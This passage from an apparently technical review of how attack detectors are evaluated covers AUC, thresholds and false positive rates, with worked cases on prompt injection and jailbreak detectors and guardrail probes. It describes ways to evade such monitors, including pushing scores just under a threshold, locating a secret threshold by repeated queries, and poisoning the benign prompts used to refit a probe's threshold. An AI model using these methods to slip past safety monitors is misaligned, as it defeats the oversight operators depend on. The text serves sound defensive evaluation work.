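| Positive | Negative | Probability | Order of the scores |
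|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | passed | t(1 − f) | right |
| missed | flagged | (1 − t)f | wrong |
| flagged | flagged | tf | unknown |
| missed | passed | (1 − t)(1 − f) | unknown |

If every pair of unknown order is wrong, the AUC is t(1 − f). If every such pair is right, only the second row counts against the detector. Therefore

t(1 − f) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

A single operating point, with true positive rate (TPR) t and false positive rate (FPR) f, limits the AUC only to a range, and both ends of that range are possible. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) derives the limits from the shape of the ROC curve. The lowest curve through the point stays at zero until the FPR reaches f, then jumps to t and stays there until the FPR reaches 1. The highest curve starts at t and jumps to 1 at f. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.25, the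 AUC can be anything from 0.60 to 0.95.

Many detectors operate at a much lower false positive rate than that. At f = 0.01, the limits are:

| TPR | Lowest possible AUC | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.995 |
| 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

The first row means that a detector can miss every attack and still have an AUC of 0.99. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and every malicious prompt scores 0.4. Of 100 benign prompts, one scores 0.9 and the other 99 score below 0.3. The detector flags only the benign prompt that scores 0.9. Each malicious prompt still outranks 99 of the 100 benign prompts, so the AUC is 0.99. *Beyond AUROC* reports a less extreme version of this in real jailbreak detectors, with high AUCs and low detection rates at the chosen threshold.

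The last row shows that good detection at a low FPR guarantees a high AUC, although the converse does not hold. If the detector catches every attack at an FPR of 0.01, each attack outranks at least 99% of the negatives. The AUC is then at least 0.99, even if the remaining 1% of negatives outrank every attack.

Solving the two inequalities for t makes this more precise. For a known AUC and a chosen f,

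1 − (1 − AUC)/f ≤ t ≤ AUC/(1 − f)

where a lower limit below 0 or an upper limit above 1 has no effect. At f = 0.01, an AUC of 0.5 means that the detector catches at most 50.5% of positives, so a low AUC is informative. An AUC of 0.99 allows any detection rate from 0 to 1, and it takes an AUC of 0.999 to guarantee 90%. In general, the AUC guarantees some detection only at false positive rates above 1 − AUC.

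*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) reports the AUC as a supplement to the ASR for a detector of attacks on a model that takes both images and text. The AUC exceeds 0.90 for every attack, with a mean of 0.942, and the paper presents it as a way to separate the detector's quality from the choice of operating point. The AUC does remove the effect of the threshold, but a value of 0.942 does not by itself guarantee that the detector catches any attacks at a false positive rate below 5.8%. It therefore cannot replace the ASR for a detector that has to run at a 1% false positive rate.

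These limits hold only if t, f and the AUC come from the same set of scores, so a TPR measured under one attack does not limit the AUC under another.

Reporting a second operating point can narrow the range considerably. Suppose the detector that catches nothing at an FPR of 0.01 catches 90% of positives at an FPR of 0.05. The two thresholds sort the scores into three bins:

| Bin | Share of negatives | Share of positives |
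|---|---|---|
| below both thresholds | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| between them | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| above both | 0.01 | 0 |

A positive in the middle bin always outranks a negative in the lowest one, so the AUC is at least 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The order is unknown only for pairs that share a bin, which make up 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.131 of all pairs. The AUC therefore lies between 0.855 and 0.986, compared with a range of 0 to 0.99 from the first operating point alone.

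*Sharp identification and finite-sample inference for AUC from binned data* (Xu and Tan, 2026) gives the rule for any number of bins. One of its examples uses age as the score to distinguish patients whose heart recordings indicate a heart attack from those with normal recordings. With ages grouped into six bands and ties counting half, the AUC is 0.742, but the exact ages could give any AUC from 0.666 to 0.818.

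Xu and Tan narrow the range further by assuming a limit on how well the scores separate the classes inside each bin. That assumption can be reasonable when the binned values are ages. It is much harder to justify after an attack, because the attacker may have chosen where in the bin the positives end up. Attack A, for example, put all four positives at the top of the unflagged scores.

### An attack that raises AUC

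In the examples so far, AUC either did not fall or rose along with detection. In a small example by Hou and colleagues, the attack lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises AUC from 0.714 to 0.762. These figures are consistent with ten inputs, three of one class and seven of the other. Those inputs form 21 pairs, so AUC would rise from 15/21 to 16/21.

The four numbers do not determine the full ranking. Here is one set of scores that produces them, with three positives and a threshold of 0.5:

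| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 0.15, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.22, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Negatives | 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.51, 0.52, 0.55 |
| Correct decisions | 2 + 6 = 8 of 10 | 2 + 4 = 6 of 10 |
| Pairs in the right order | 1 + 7 + 7 = 15 of 21 | 2 + 7 + 7 = 16 of 21 |

Two negatives rise from 0.35 and 0.40 to just above the threshold and become false alarms. This doesn't change the order of any positive-negative pair, because both negatives were already above the positive at 0.15 and are still below the other two positives. The missed positive rises from 0.15 to 0.22 and overtakes the negative at 0.20. The detector still misses it, so this second change doesn't affect accuracy, but it raises the AUC because one more pair is ranked correctly.

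An attack can increase the AUC only if it moves some scores in the detector's favour, since lowering the scores of positives and raising those of negatives can never increase it. An attacker who cares only about accuracy has no reason to lower the score of a positive that the detector already misses, or to avoid raising it by accident.

Hou and colleagues use the example to argue that training on attacks aimed at accuracy may not protect the AUC. The example proves that accuracy and AUC can move in opposite directions, but not that they often do. In the same paper's experiments, the AUC fell in all 108 combinations of 18 classifiers and six attacks, but by very different amounts. One classifier's AUC fell from 0.646 on clean data to 0.516 after a single-step attack and to 0.004 after the strongest attack.

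### How often AUC and accuracy agree

Sterneck and colleagues, who built detectors of adversarial images, write that AUC and accuracy "generally follow each other", especially for white-box attacks. Their paper gives both figures for 16 tests. In 11 of these, the AUC is 1 and accuracy is at least 0.981, so most of the agreement comes from detectors that made hardly any errors. The 16 also include the case with an AUC of 0.999 and an accuracy of 0.504, where almost every score was below the threshold.

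The remaining four tests used transfer attacks on a harder set of images. There the two measures did fall together, but at different rates:

| AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.364 | 0.430 |
| 0.252 | 0.402 |
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 0 | 0.377 |

The detector flagged nearly all the clean images and about three-quarters of the adversarial ones. In the last two tests, it ranked the two classes in completely reversed order, but someone who saw only the accuracy might think it was somewhat worse than guessing.

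There are good mathematical reasons to expect agreement under some conditions. Ling, Huang and Zhang (2003), in *AUC*, consider test sets with equal classes and a threshold at the exact middle of the ranking, so that the classifier flags half the inputs. Under those conditions, an accuracy of r implies

r² ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − r)²

This is a special case of the limits that one operating point places on AUC. If the classifier flags as many inputs as there are positives, it raises one false alarm for every positive it misses, so t = r and f = 1 − r. If accuracy is 0.9, the AUC must then be between 0.81 and 0.99.

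These ranges overlap, so accuracy and AUC can disagree. Ling and colleagues give the example of a classifier with an accuracy of 0.6 and an AUC of 0.84, and another with an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUC of 0.64. To see how common such cases are, they listed every possible ranking of a small balanced test set and compared all pairs of rankings. Among pairs that differed on both measures, the same ranking scored higher on both in 96.3% of cases with ten inputs and in 93.5% with 16. They write that this share seems to approach 94% as test sets grow, but at 16 inputs it was already below that and still falling.

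Those percentages treat every ranking as equally likely. So does the analysis by Cortes and Mohri (2003), in *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization*, who calculated the average AUC over all rankings with the same number of errors. It rises steadily with accuracy, and in a balanced test set it equals accuracy. For given error rates, the average is

average AUC = 1 − (FPR + share of positives missed)/2

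which is the balanced accuracy. It is also the midpoint of the range that one operating point allows. If nothing is known about how the scores are arranged on either side of the threshold, balanced accuracy is therefore a sensible guess for the AUC.

The attacker arranges the scores, so something is usually known about their order after an attack. Balanced accuracy ignores that order within the flagged and unflagged groups, so it can be a poor estimate of AUC. After attack A, balanced accuracy is 0.5, far below the AUC of 0.96, because the attack left the missed positives at the top of the unflagged scores. After attack B, balanced accuracy is 0.7, above the AUC of 0.56, because the attack sent two of the missed positives to the bottom.

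A frozen threshold, set on unattacked data and kept during the attack, also breaks the condition that Ling and colleagues rely on. After attack A, the detector flags none of the ten inputs instead of five. If the threshold were placed in the middle of each ranking, accuracy would be 8/10 after A and 6/10 after B, and both accuracy and AUC would show that B does more damage.

Accuracy and AUC can disagree even without an attacker. Cortes and Mohri found that rankings with the same accuracy vary more in AUC when the classes are unequal in size and when there are more errors. They also compared RankBoost, a learning method that optimises the ranking directly, with published results for another method designed to raise the AUC. RankBoost had the higher AUC and the lower accuracy on all five datasets where both measures were available for both methods. On one of them, RankBoost had an AUC of 78.5%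 and an accuracy of 45.3%, while the other method had an AUC of 73.3% and an accuracy of 71.1%.

AUC and accuracy should therefore move together when the classes are about equal in size, the detector flags roughly the right number of inputs, and its errors are scattered through the ranking. If a one-sided attack succeeds on many positives while the threshold is frozen, at least the second condition fails, because the detector loses those flags and gains no new ones.

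### Telling the explanations apart

A high ASR alone does not show whether the detector has stopped ranking positives above negatives or still ranks them correctly but scores the positives below the threshold. Low scores on the missed positives do not show this either. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released prompt injection detectors at thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate on an ordinary benchmark. They missed between 1% and 97% of injections, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. The missed injections had average scores of 0.01 or less, so they were not near misses.

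The detector with an AUC of 0.999 that Sterneck and colleagues tested also gave very low scores to the positives it missed, but it scored the clean images even lower. Lowering the threshold easily catches a positive that scores 0.01 if benign inputs score 0.0001, but no threshold can separate them if benign inputs also score 0.01.

A low ASR, by contrast, does restrict the AUC. After a one-sided attack, the TPR is the clean TPR times (1 − ASR), so

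AUC ≥ clean TPR × (1 − ASR) × (1 − FPR)

With a clean TPR of 0.95, an ASR of 10% and an FPR of 0.01, the AUC is at least 0.846. If a paper reports both a low ASR and a low AUC, the detector either caught few positives before the attack or flags many negatives, perhaps because the attack changed them too.

The table covers the combinations a reader is likely to see, using the same reasoning. Here, ASR is the share of originally detected positives that the classifier misses after the attack.

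| Pattern | What it can mean | What would tell the explanations apart |
|---|---|---|
| High ASR, high AUC | The attack stopped just below the threshold, or something lowered all scores together, or the positives fell as far as they could and still outrank most negatives | AUC under a score-minimising attack; average score of the negatives before and after |
| High ASR, low AUC | The attacked positives score no higher than ordinary negatives, or the attack also raised the negatives | AUC with only the positives attacked |
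| Middling ASR, low AUC | The attack sent some positives to the bottom and failed on the rest, or it raised many negatives | Scores of the missed positives; FPR after the attack |
| Low ASR, low AUC | The detector missed most positives before the attack, or it now flags many negatives | Clean TPR; FPR before and after |
| High ASR, accuracy almost unchanged | Positives are rare in the test set, or the detector caught few of them before the attack | Share of positives; clean TPR |
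| Accuracy falls, AUC rises | The attack moved some scores in the detector's favour, on inputs it already got wrong or on inputs it still gets right | AUC recalculated with the more harmful of each input's original and attacked scores; direction of change for each group |
| TPR and AUC both rise | The alteration makes positives easier to recognise, or it raises the score of any input | FPR on negatives with the same alteration |
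| AUC of 0, accuracy of 0.5 with equal classes | The ranking is reversed, and the detector flags either nothing or everything | TPR |

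## How the choice of threshold changes the result

Accuracy, TPR, FPR and attack success rate all depend on a threshold. Two researchers could run the same attack on the same detector, get the same scores and still report very different levels of robustness because they set the threshold differently. Most papers use one of four rules:

| Threshold | What the defender must know | Possible in use? | How it can mislead |
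|---|---|---|---|
| Default, such as 0.5 | Nothing | Yes | Often understates what the detector could do with a better threshold |
| Frozen at a target FPR | Scores of clean negatives | Yes | Can err either way if the negatives' scores have changed since |
| Refitted on attacked or shifted data | Examples of the new data, usually with labels | Only after the change, and only for similar data | Overstates robustness if the attacker can respond |
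| Best value on the test set | The true label of every test input | No | Overstates robustness |

### Default and frozen thresholds

A threshold of 0.5 makes the fewest errors if the scores are accurate probabilities for the inputs the detector will face. Suppose they are accurate for training data with equal classes, but only a share p of the inputs in use are positive. The odds that an input with score s is positive are then

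s/(1 − s) × p/(1 − p)

These odds reach 1 when s = 1 − p, so if 1% of inputs are positive, the threshold that makes the fewest errors is 0.99. An attack that lowers the positives' scores lowers the best threshold. Yang and colleagues prove that 0.5 generally stops being optimal when either the class sizes or the positives themselves change. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) adds that 0.5 can be a poor choice when one kind of error does more harm than the other.

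Fixing the threshold at a target FPR avoids having to guess how common attacks will be. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), an early defence against adversarial images, uses the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of legitimate images exceed. Only legitimate images are used to set the threshold, so it does not depend on any attack. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) also fixes the FPR at 5%, although it notes that the best threshold depends on how likely an attack is. The AI-art study instead tries 99 thresholds on validation data and fixes the one with the highest balanced accuracy, which requires labelled positives but not attacked ones.

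A threshold keeps its target FPR only if the benign scores don't shift. It may miss the target on real-user traffic, as *Beyond AUROC* warns, or when a developer updates the model underneath the detector. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested the effect of updates on probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold for a 1% FPR, then swapped in a later version of the language model without changing the probe or threshold. In 11 of 18 tests, the FPR at least doubled or at least halved.

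In the worst case, an update with no attacker involved raised the FPR from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.0058. The detection rate also rose, from 40% to 79%, so anyone who tracked only missed attacks would have seen an improvement. Another update, also with no attacker involved, lowered the detection rate from 74% to 37%, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

Shire and Kim ran stored benign prompts through the new model and used the scores to reset the threshold. In nine tests, this brought the average FPR to within 2% of its target, but it did not always restore detection. In the case where the FPR had reached 15.12%, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update. This method requires the defender to have kept the prompts themselves, because scores from the old model can't be used to set the new threshold.

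### Refitting after an attack

Refitting the threshold after attack A restores the detector's accuracy. The five negatives score between 0.05 and 0.40. After the attack, one positive scores 0.35 and the other four score 0.49, so accuracy at the frozen threshold of 0.5 is 5/10. At a threshold of 0.45, the detector flags those four positives and no negatives, and accuracy returns to 9/10.

Attack B left the positives with scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 7/10, and no other threshold does better. Lowering it to 0.35 would catch one more positive but also flag the negative at 0.40. To catch the two positives at 0.01, the detector would have to flag every negative. Attack A therefore looks more damaging than B when the threshold is frozen, but less damaging when it is refitted.

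But attack A stopped at 0.49 only because the threshold was 0.5. If the defender moves the threshold to 0.45 and the attacker responds with the same limit of 0.50 per score, the positives can fall to 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45. Those scores give the following results:

| Threshold | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5/10 |
| 0.45 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6/10 |
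| 0.40 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6/10 |
| 0.30 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6/10 |
| 0.20 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 6/10 |
| 0.10 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5/10 |

The 9/10 therefore assumes that the defender chooses the threshold after seeing the attack. If the attacker can respond to the threshold instead, no threshold gives more than 6/10. Which figure is more realistic depends on how quickly each side can adapt. A spam filter that its operator refits every day may do well against spammers who keep sending last week's messages, but badly against one who tests each message on the current filter before sending it.

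Refitting the threshold is much less misleading after a score-minimising attack, because the attacker cannot improve on that attack when the threshold changes. The defender still needs labelled attacked inputs to refit it, and the new threshold has to work on inputs that the defender did not use to choose it.

### The best threshold on the test set

Choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy on the test set can make a useless detector look useful. If a detector gives random scores to five positives and five negatives, its accuracy averages 50% at any threshold chosen in advance, but 65% if the researcher picks the best threshold for each set of scores. With 1,000 inputs of each class, the second average falls to about 51.4%, so the effect is small in a large test set. After an attack, the larger problem is that choosing the threshold this way requires the labels of the attacked inputs,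 which the defender would not have.

A best-case threshold can show that no threshold would have worked. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) tried the whole range of thresholds on three kinds of detector they had trained. They looked for an F1 score, which reflects both detection and false alarms, of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 0.10 on benign prompts related to security. No threshold met both targets in any training run. Because the search could use the test labels, a defender without them could not have met both targets on those prompts either.

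Their results also give a reason not to copy a threshold from one model to another. For one architecture, the threshold with the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across training runs that differed only in random seed.

### A misplaced threshold or a lost ranking

Low accuracy at one threshold can mean that the threshold is in the wrong place, or that the scores no longer separate the classes. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) simulated both faults. Shifting all the scores by the same amount cut accuracy from 0.735 to 0.550 and left the AUC unchanged. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When Varshney weakened the signal that distinguishes the classes, refitting recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss.

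Yang and colleagues' image detectors provide a real example of each. At the default threshold, the detector RINE had an accuracy of 53.2% on images from the generator GLIDE, and the detector CNNSpot had 50.2% on images from the generator VQDM, so both looked nearly useless. RINE had still been ranking the images well, and its accuracy rose to 97.3% when the researchers refitted the thresholds with about 100 labelled images from the test data. CNNSpot had not been ranking them well, and its accuracy rose only to 51.2%.

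Yang and colleagues also have a version that needs no labels and is meant to put the threshold between the two clusters of scores. It worked almost as well for RINE (95.7% accuracy), but it reduced CNNSpot's accuracy to 40.1%, presumably because the scores no longer formed two groups that matched the classes.

### Prompt injection detectors at frozen thresholds

Biswas tested whether thresholds set on one kind of prompt injection would work on others, using four detectors. Three were released detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. The fourth was a general-purpose language model. Biswas asked it whether each input contained an injection and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

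Biswas set each threshold to give a 1% FPR on 399 ordinary benign prompts, then kept it fixed. Only about four of those prompts scored above each threshold, so its exact position is rather uncertain. The released detectors had very low thresholds, between 0.004 and 0.028.

The attacks came from existing datasets. Some were direct injections or jailbreaks, which a user types as a standalone prompt. Others were indirect, with an instruction added to the end of an email or a table. Biswas divided the indirect ones into harmful text, such as scams, and behaviour hijacks, which make the model do something other than its task, such as answer in emoji or in another language. The detectors missed these shares of the attacks:

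| Detector | Direct | Jailbreak | Indirect, harmful text | Indirect, hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Language-model judge | 31.2% | 8.1% | 46.7% | 80.5% |

These attacks were not optimised against the detectors, so the results show how the detectors perform when the kind of attack changes, but not what a determined attacker could achieve. All the indirect attacks also use the same collection of documents and put the instruction in the same place.

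The hijacks were the hardest for every detector, but the reasons differed. For the three released detectors, Biswas also refitted the threshold to a 1% FPR on the benign emails and tables:

| Detector on hijacks | AUC | FPR, frozen threshold | Missed, frozen | Missed, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.424 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.625 | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
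| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.585 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Language-model judge | 0.909 | 0.1% | 80.5% | – |

ProtectAI-v2's scores no longer rank hijacks above benign documents. At its frozen threshold it flagged 30.7% of the hijacks and 39.7% of the benign documents, so flagging documents at random at the same rate would have caught more hijacks. Refitting the threshold lowered the detection rate further, because so many benign documents scored near 1 that the threshold had to rise almost to 1.

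The judge mostly still ranks hijacks above benign documents, but its threshold is too high for them. The AUC proves that a better balance exists. If J is the largest amount by which the TPR exceeds the FPR at any threshold, the ROC curve cannot rise above a line J higher than the diagonal. The area under that line, cut off at a TPR of 1, is 1 − (1 − J)²/2, so

J ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC))

An AUC of 0.909 means that at least one threshold has a TPR 57 percentage points or more above its FPR. At the frozen threshold, the difference was only 19 percentage points.

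Biswas concludes that only the judge's threshold is wrong, but this may be too optimistic for a defender who can accept an FPR of at most 1%. Given the judge's AUC and its frozen operating point, its detection rate at that FPR could be anywhere from 19.5% to about 92%. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an AUC of 0.894 on the harmful injections, almost as high as the judge's on hijacks, yet it missed 68.3% of those injections after Biswas refitted its threshold to a 1% FPR.

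The miss rate also depends on which benign data are used to set the threshold. ProtectAI-v2 missed 13.6% of jailbreaks when its threshold was set for a 1% FPR on the ordinary prompts. At the same FPR, it missed 58.1% when the threshold was set on the emails and tables, and 94.7% when it was set on benign prompts containing words typical of injections. Describing a threshold as "set for a 1% FPR" is therefore incomplete without naming the benign data.

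A missed injection does not always do harm. Biswas ran the indirect injections on two language models without other defences, and 41% worked on one model and 43% on the other. The injections that the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught.

### How confident the misses were

Biswas also introduced a measure called severity, the average of one minus the score over the missed attacks. If M is the set of missed attacks and pᵢ is the score of attack i, then

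S = (1/|M|) × Σ (1 − pᵢ), with the sum over the attacks in M

Severity is meant to measure how badly the scores of missed attacks would mislead someone who read them as probabilities, for example to send only uncertain cases to a person. Three missed attacks with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would have a severity of 0.98.

Average calibration error, the usual measure of whether scores match real frequencies, can hide this when attacks are rare. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on the harmful injections, the error was 0.062 over all 838 inputs but 0.907 on the 60 attacks among them.

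Severity (S) was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure it. These high values partly follow from the definition, because a missed attack must score below the threshold t, so S is always above 1 − t. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a threshold of 0.004, so its severity could not have been below 0.996. Its severity on hijacks was 0.998, the same as if the scores were spread evenly between 0 and the threshold. Biswas acknowledges this lower limit but notes that the average score of missed attacks was well below the threshold, sometimes by a factor of almost 30.

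Severity also doesn't show whether the threshold is misplaced or the ranking is lost. On hijacks, the judge had a severity of 1.000 and ProtectAI-v2 had 0.993, but a different threshold could help only the judge.

### From 4.82% to 99.55%

A detector of attacks on mobile phone networks shows how large the effect of refitting can be. Hussain, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-DDoS*, trained a neural network to look at traffic in 81 neighbouring cells of a phone network and score each cell for signs of attack. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of positives caught with the share of flags that are correct:

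F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

On simulated floods of text messages, the detector's F1 score was 4.82% at a threshold of 0.5 and 99.55% at 0.05. The false positive rate was 0% at the lower threshold, and it must have been 0% at the higher one too, because raising the threshold cannot add false positives. The F1 scores therefore imply that lowering the threshold raised the detection rate from about 2.5% to 99.1% without any false alarms. The AUC was 1.0, so the detector ranked the attacked cells correctly, but it gave nearly all of them scores below 0.5.

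Hussain and colleagues chose the new threshold using labelled examples of the same attack. They had 168 simulated attack grids, each a snapshot of the 81 cells, and used 84 to choose the threshold and the other 84 to test it. This is better than choosing it on the test set, and it supports their conclusion that the detector had learned to recognise the attack. But a defender would need similar labelled attacks to find the threshold, and Hussain and colleagues treat 0.5 as the realistic setting because the type of attack is unknown when the detector is in use.

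The 0% FPR was also measured only on untouched cells in grids under attack, because both halves contained only such grids, so it doesn't show how often the detector would flag cells on an ordinary day. Lowering the threshold doesn't always help. In the same paper, a detector trained for a different attack caught every attacked cell in one test at a threshold of 0.5, but about half of its flags were false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased its F1 from 66.8% to 86.3%.

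### What the attacker knows about the threshold

Attack A works only if the attacker knows the threshold. If the defender had secretly used 0.45 from the start, the detector would still have flagged all four positives, which scored 0.49, and the attack success rate would have been 0% instead of 100%. A test in which the attacker has the wrong threshold can therefore make a detector look far more robust than it is.

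Keeping the threshold secret gives little protection if the attacker can compute the scores and see the detector's decisions. The attacker can submit an input that scores 0.5, then one that scores 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the decision, and keep halving the range. Seven decisions are enough to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.01. An attacker who can't do this can still push every score as low as possible, though this requires larger changes to the inputs.

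When a defender refits the threshold, an attacker can also target the data used to choose it. In their study of model updates, Shire and Kim reset thresholds using 1,000 stored benign prompts, allowing at most ten to score at or above the new threshold. They then replaced ten of the stored prompts with harmful ones that the probe scored very highly. Because those ten reached the limit, the threshold rose above the scores of all the remaining benign prompts, and the probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

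If the defender refits on live traffic, the attacker may not need access to stored data. Shire and Kim also tried a rule that keeps the flagged share of traffic constant. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, the flagged share stayed the same, so the detection rate fell to between 21% and 32%. An attacker could cause this drop by sending more attacks.

### Buying detection with false alarms

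A defender can catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms. In the table of results after the attacker responds, lowering the threshold from 0.45 to 0.20 raises the detection rate from 20% to 80%, but the detector now flags three of the five negatives, and accuracy stays at 6/10. A paper that reported only the detection rate would make the detector seem much more robust at the lower threshold.

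*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which broke ten published detectors, points out that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a detector is useful. A detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful if it catches many attacks without false alarms, or useless if it also flags most natural images.

Biswas set the threshold of the larger Prompt-Guard-2 for a 1% FPR and froze it. At that threshold, the classifier caught 78.3% of the harmful injections that Biswas hid in documents, but it also flagged 14.5% of the benign documents. With a threshold that gave a 1% FPR on those documents, it caught only 31.7% of the injections. A service that handles 9,900 benign documents a day would get more than 1,400 false alarms a day at the frozen threshold, compared with 99 at a 1% FPR.

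*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reports the attack success rate at a stated false positive rate (FPR), the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly flags. An attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer and the detector does not flag the input. The paper's main results use FPRs of 5% and 50%. It calls 50% an extreme upper bound, since a system that rejected half of all ordinary inputs would lose half its accuracy. A high attack success rate at 50% is strong evidence against a defence, because a detector with a stricter limit on false alarms would catch even fewer attacks. A low rate at that setting would be little evidence that the defence works.

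## Detection rate at a low false positive rate

A detector with a small false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because benign inputs usually far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose 100,000 prompts reach a chatbot and one in every 1,000 is malicious. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the detector catches 90 of the 100 malicious prompts and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 benign ones, so about 98% of its alarms are false. If p is the share of positives, the share of alarms that are real, or precision, is

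precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Catching every malicious prompt would raise precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Lowering the FPR helps far more. The third column of this table assumes that TPR stays at 90%, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold usually lowers the TPR. The last column shows what happens if an attack then halves the TPR.

| FPR | False alarms | False share of alarms, TPR 90% | False share of alarms, TPR 45% |
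|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 999 | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 52.6% | 68.9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10.0% | 18.2% |

A high AUC does not rule this out. The detector with 98% false alarms could have an AUC as high as 0.995, the maximum consistent with its one operating point. Many researchers therefore report the TPR at a low FPR that they fix in advance.

### Fixing the false positive rate

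Let α be the highest acceptable FPR and τ the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR at or below α. Then

TPR at FPR α = share of positives that score τ or higher

A one-sided attack doesn't change the negatives' scores, so the threshold τ stays the same. One minus the TPR after the attack is then an attack success rate over all positives, measured at the chosen false positive rate.

Under a two-sided attack, which changes negatives as well as positives, a TPR read off the ROC curve of the attacked scores uses a threshold refitted to the attacked negatives. A defender with a frozen threshold would get a different TPR and a different FPR, so both need reporting.

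Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0 and α, so it covers a range of rates instead of a single one. Dividing the area by α gives the average TPR over that range. *Beyond AUROC* cites McClish's *Analyzing a portion of the ROC curve* (1989) as earlier work on partial AUC.

Researchers scale partial AUC in several ways, so a reported value is easy to misread. Suppose a detector's TPR averages 0.40 over FPRs from 0 to 0.05. The raw area is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. Some software rescales the area so that random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, which turns 0.02 into 0.69.

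Partial AUC is still an average, so two detectors with the same partial AUC can have different TPRs at a given FPR. A detector that catches no attacks until the FPR reaches 0.04 and all of them after that has an average TPR of 0.2 over the range from 0 to 0.05, the same as a detector that catches 20% of attacks throughout. At an FPR of 1%, only the second detector catches any attacks.

### An argument from privacy research

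The best-known argument for measuring detection at a low false positive rate comes from work on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Here the attacker runs the detector, and the positives are the records that were in the training data, called members.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first reliably exposes anyone.

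They then show the problem in a real attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Against an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, this attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%. Yet among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Its TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%, and no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. It was good at recognising images that had *not* been in the training data, and was right every time among the 1% with the highest loss.

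AUC hides this because it averages over all false positive rates, including those no attacker could use. Since TPR never falls as FPR rises, the half of the curve above an FPR of 50% always accounts for at least half of the area. Carlini, Chien and colleagues recommend publishing the whole ROC curve with logarithmic axes, which stretch out the low end, and optionally the TPR at a fixed FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They prefer TPR and FPR to precision because precision, unlike the other two, depends on how common members are, which is often unknown.

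The objection to averaging over unusable false positive rates also applies to detectors under attack, as does the preference for rates that don't depend on p. The argument that a few reliable successes are enough does not carry over in the same form. An attacker who exposes 0.1% of users with certainty has succeeded, but a defender who catches 0.1% of jailbreaks with certainty has achieved almost nothing. In evasion, it is the attacker who needs only a few reliable successes, so the TPR on the kind of attack the detector catches least often matters more than the average over all kinds.

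### Jailbreak detectors on real-user prompts

*Beyond AUROC* tests both points on detectors of jailbreak prompts. Four of its five detectors use signals from inside a language model. MTK compares a prompt, layer by layer, with stored benign and malicious examples. GradSafe uses gradients, HiddenDetect uses hidden states, and the fourth is a linear probe. The fifth, a baseline, uses only the text and flags passages with high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them low probability. The researchers ran all five with four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) on twelve families of jailbreak.

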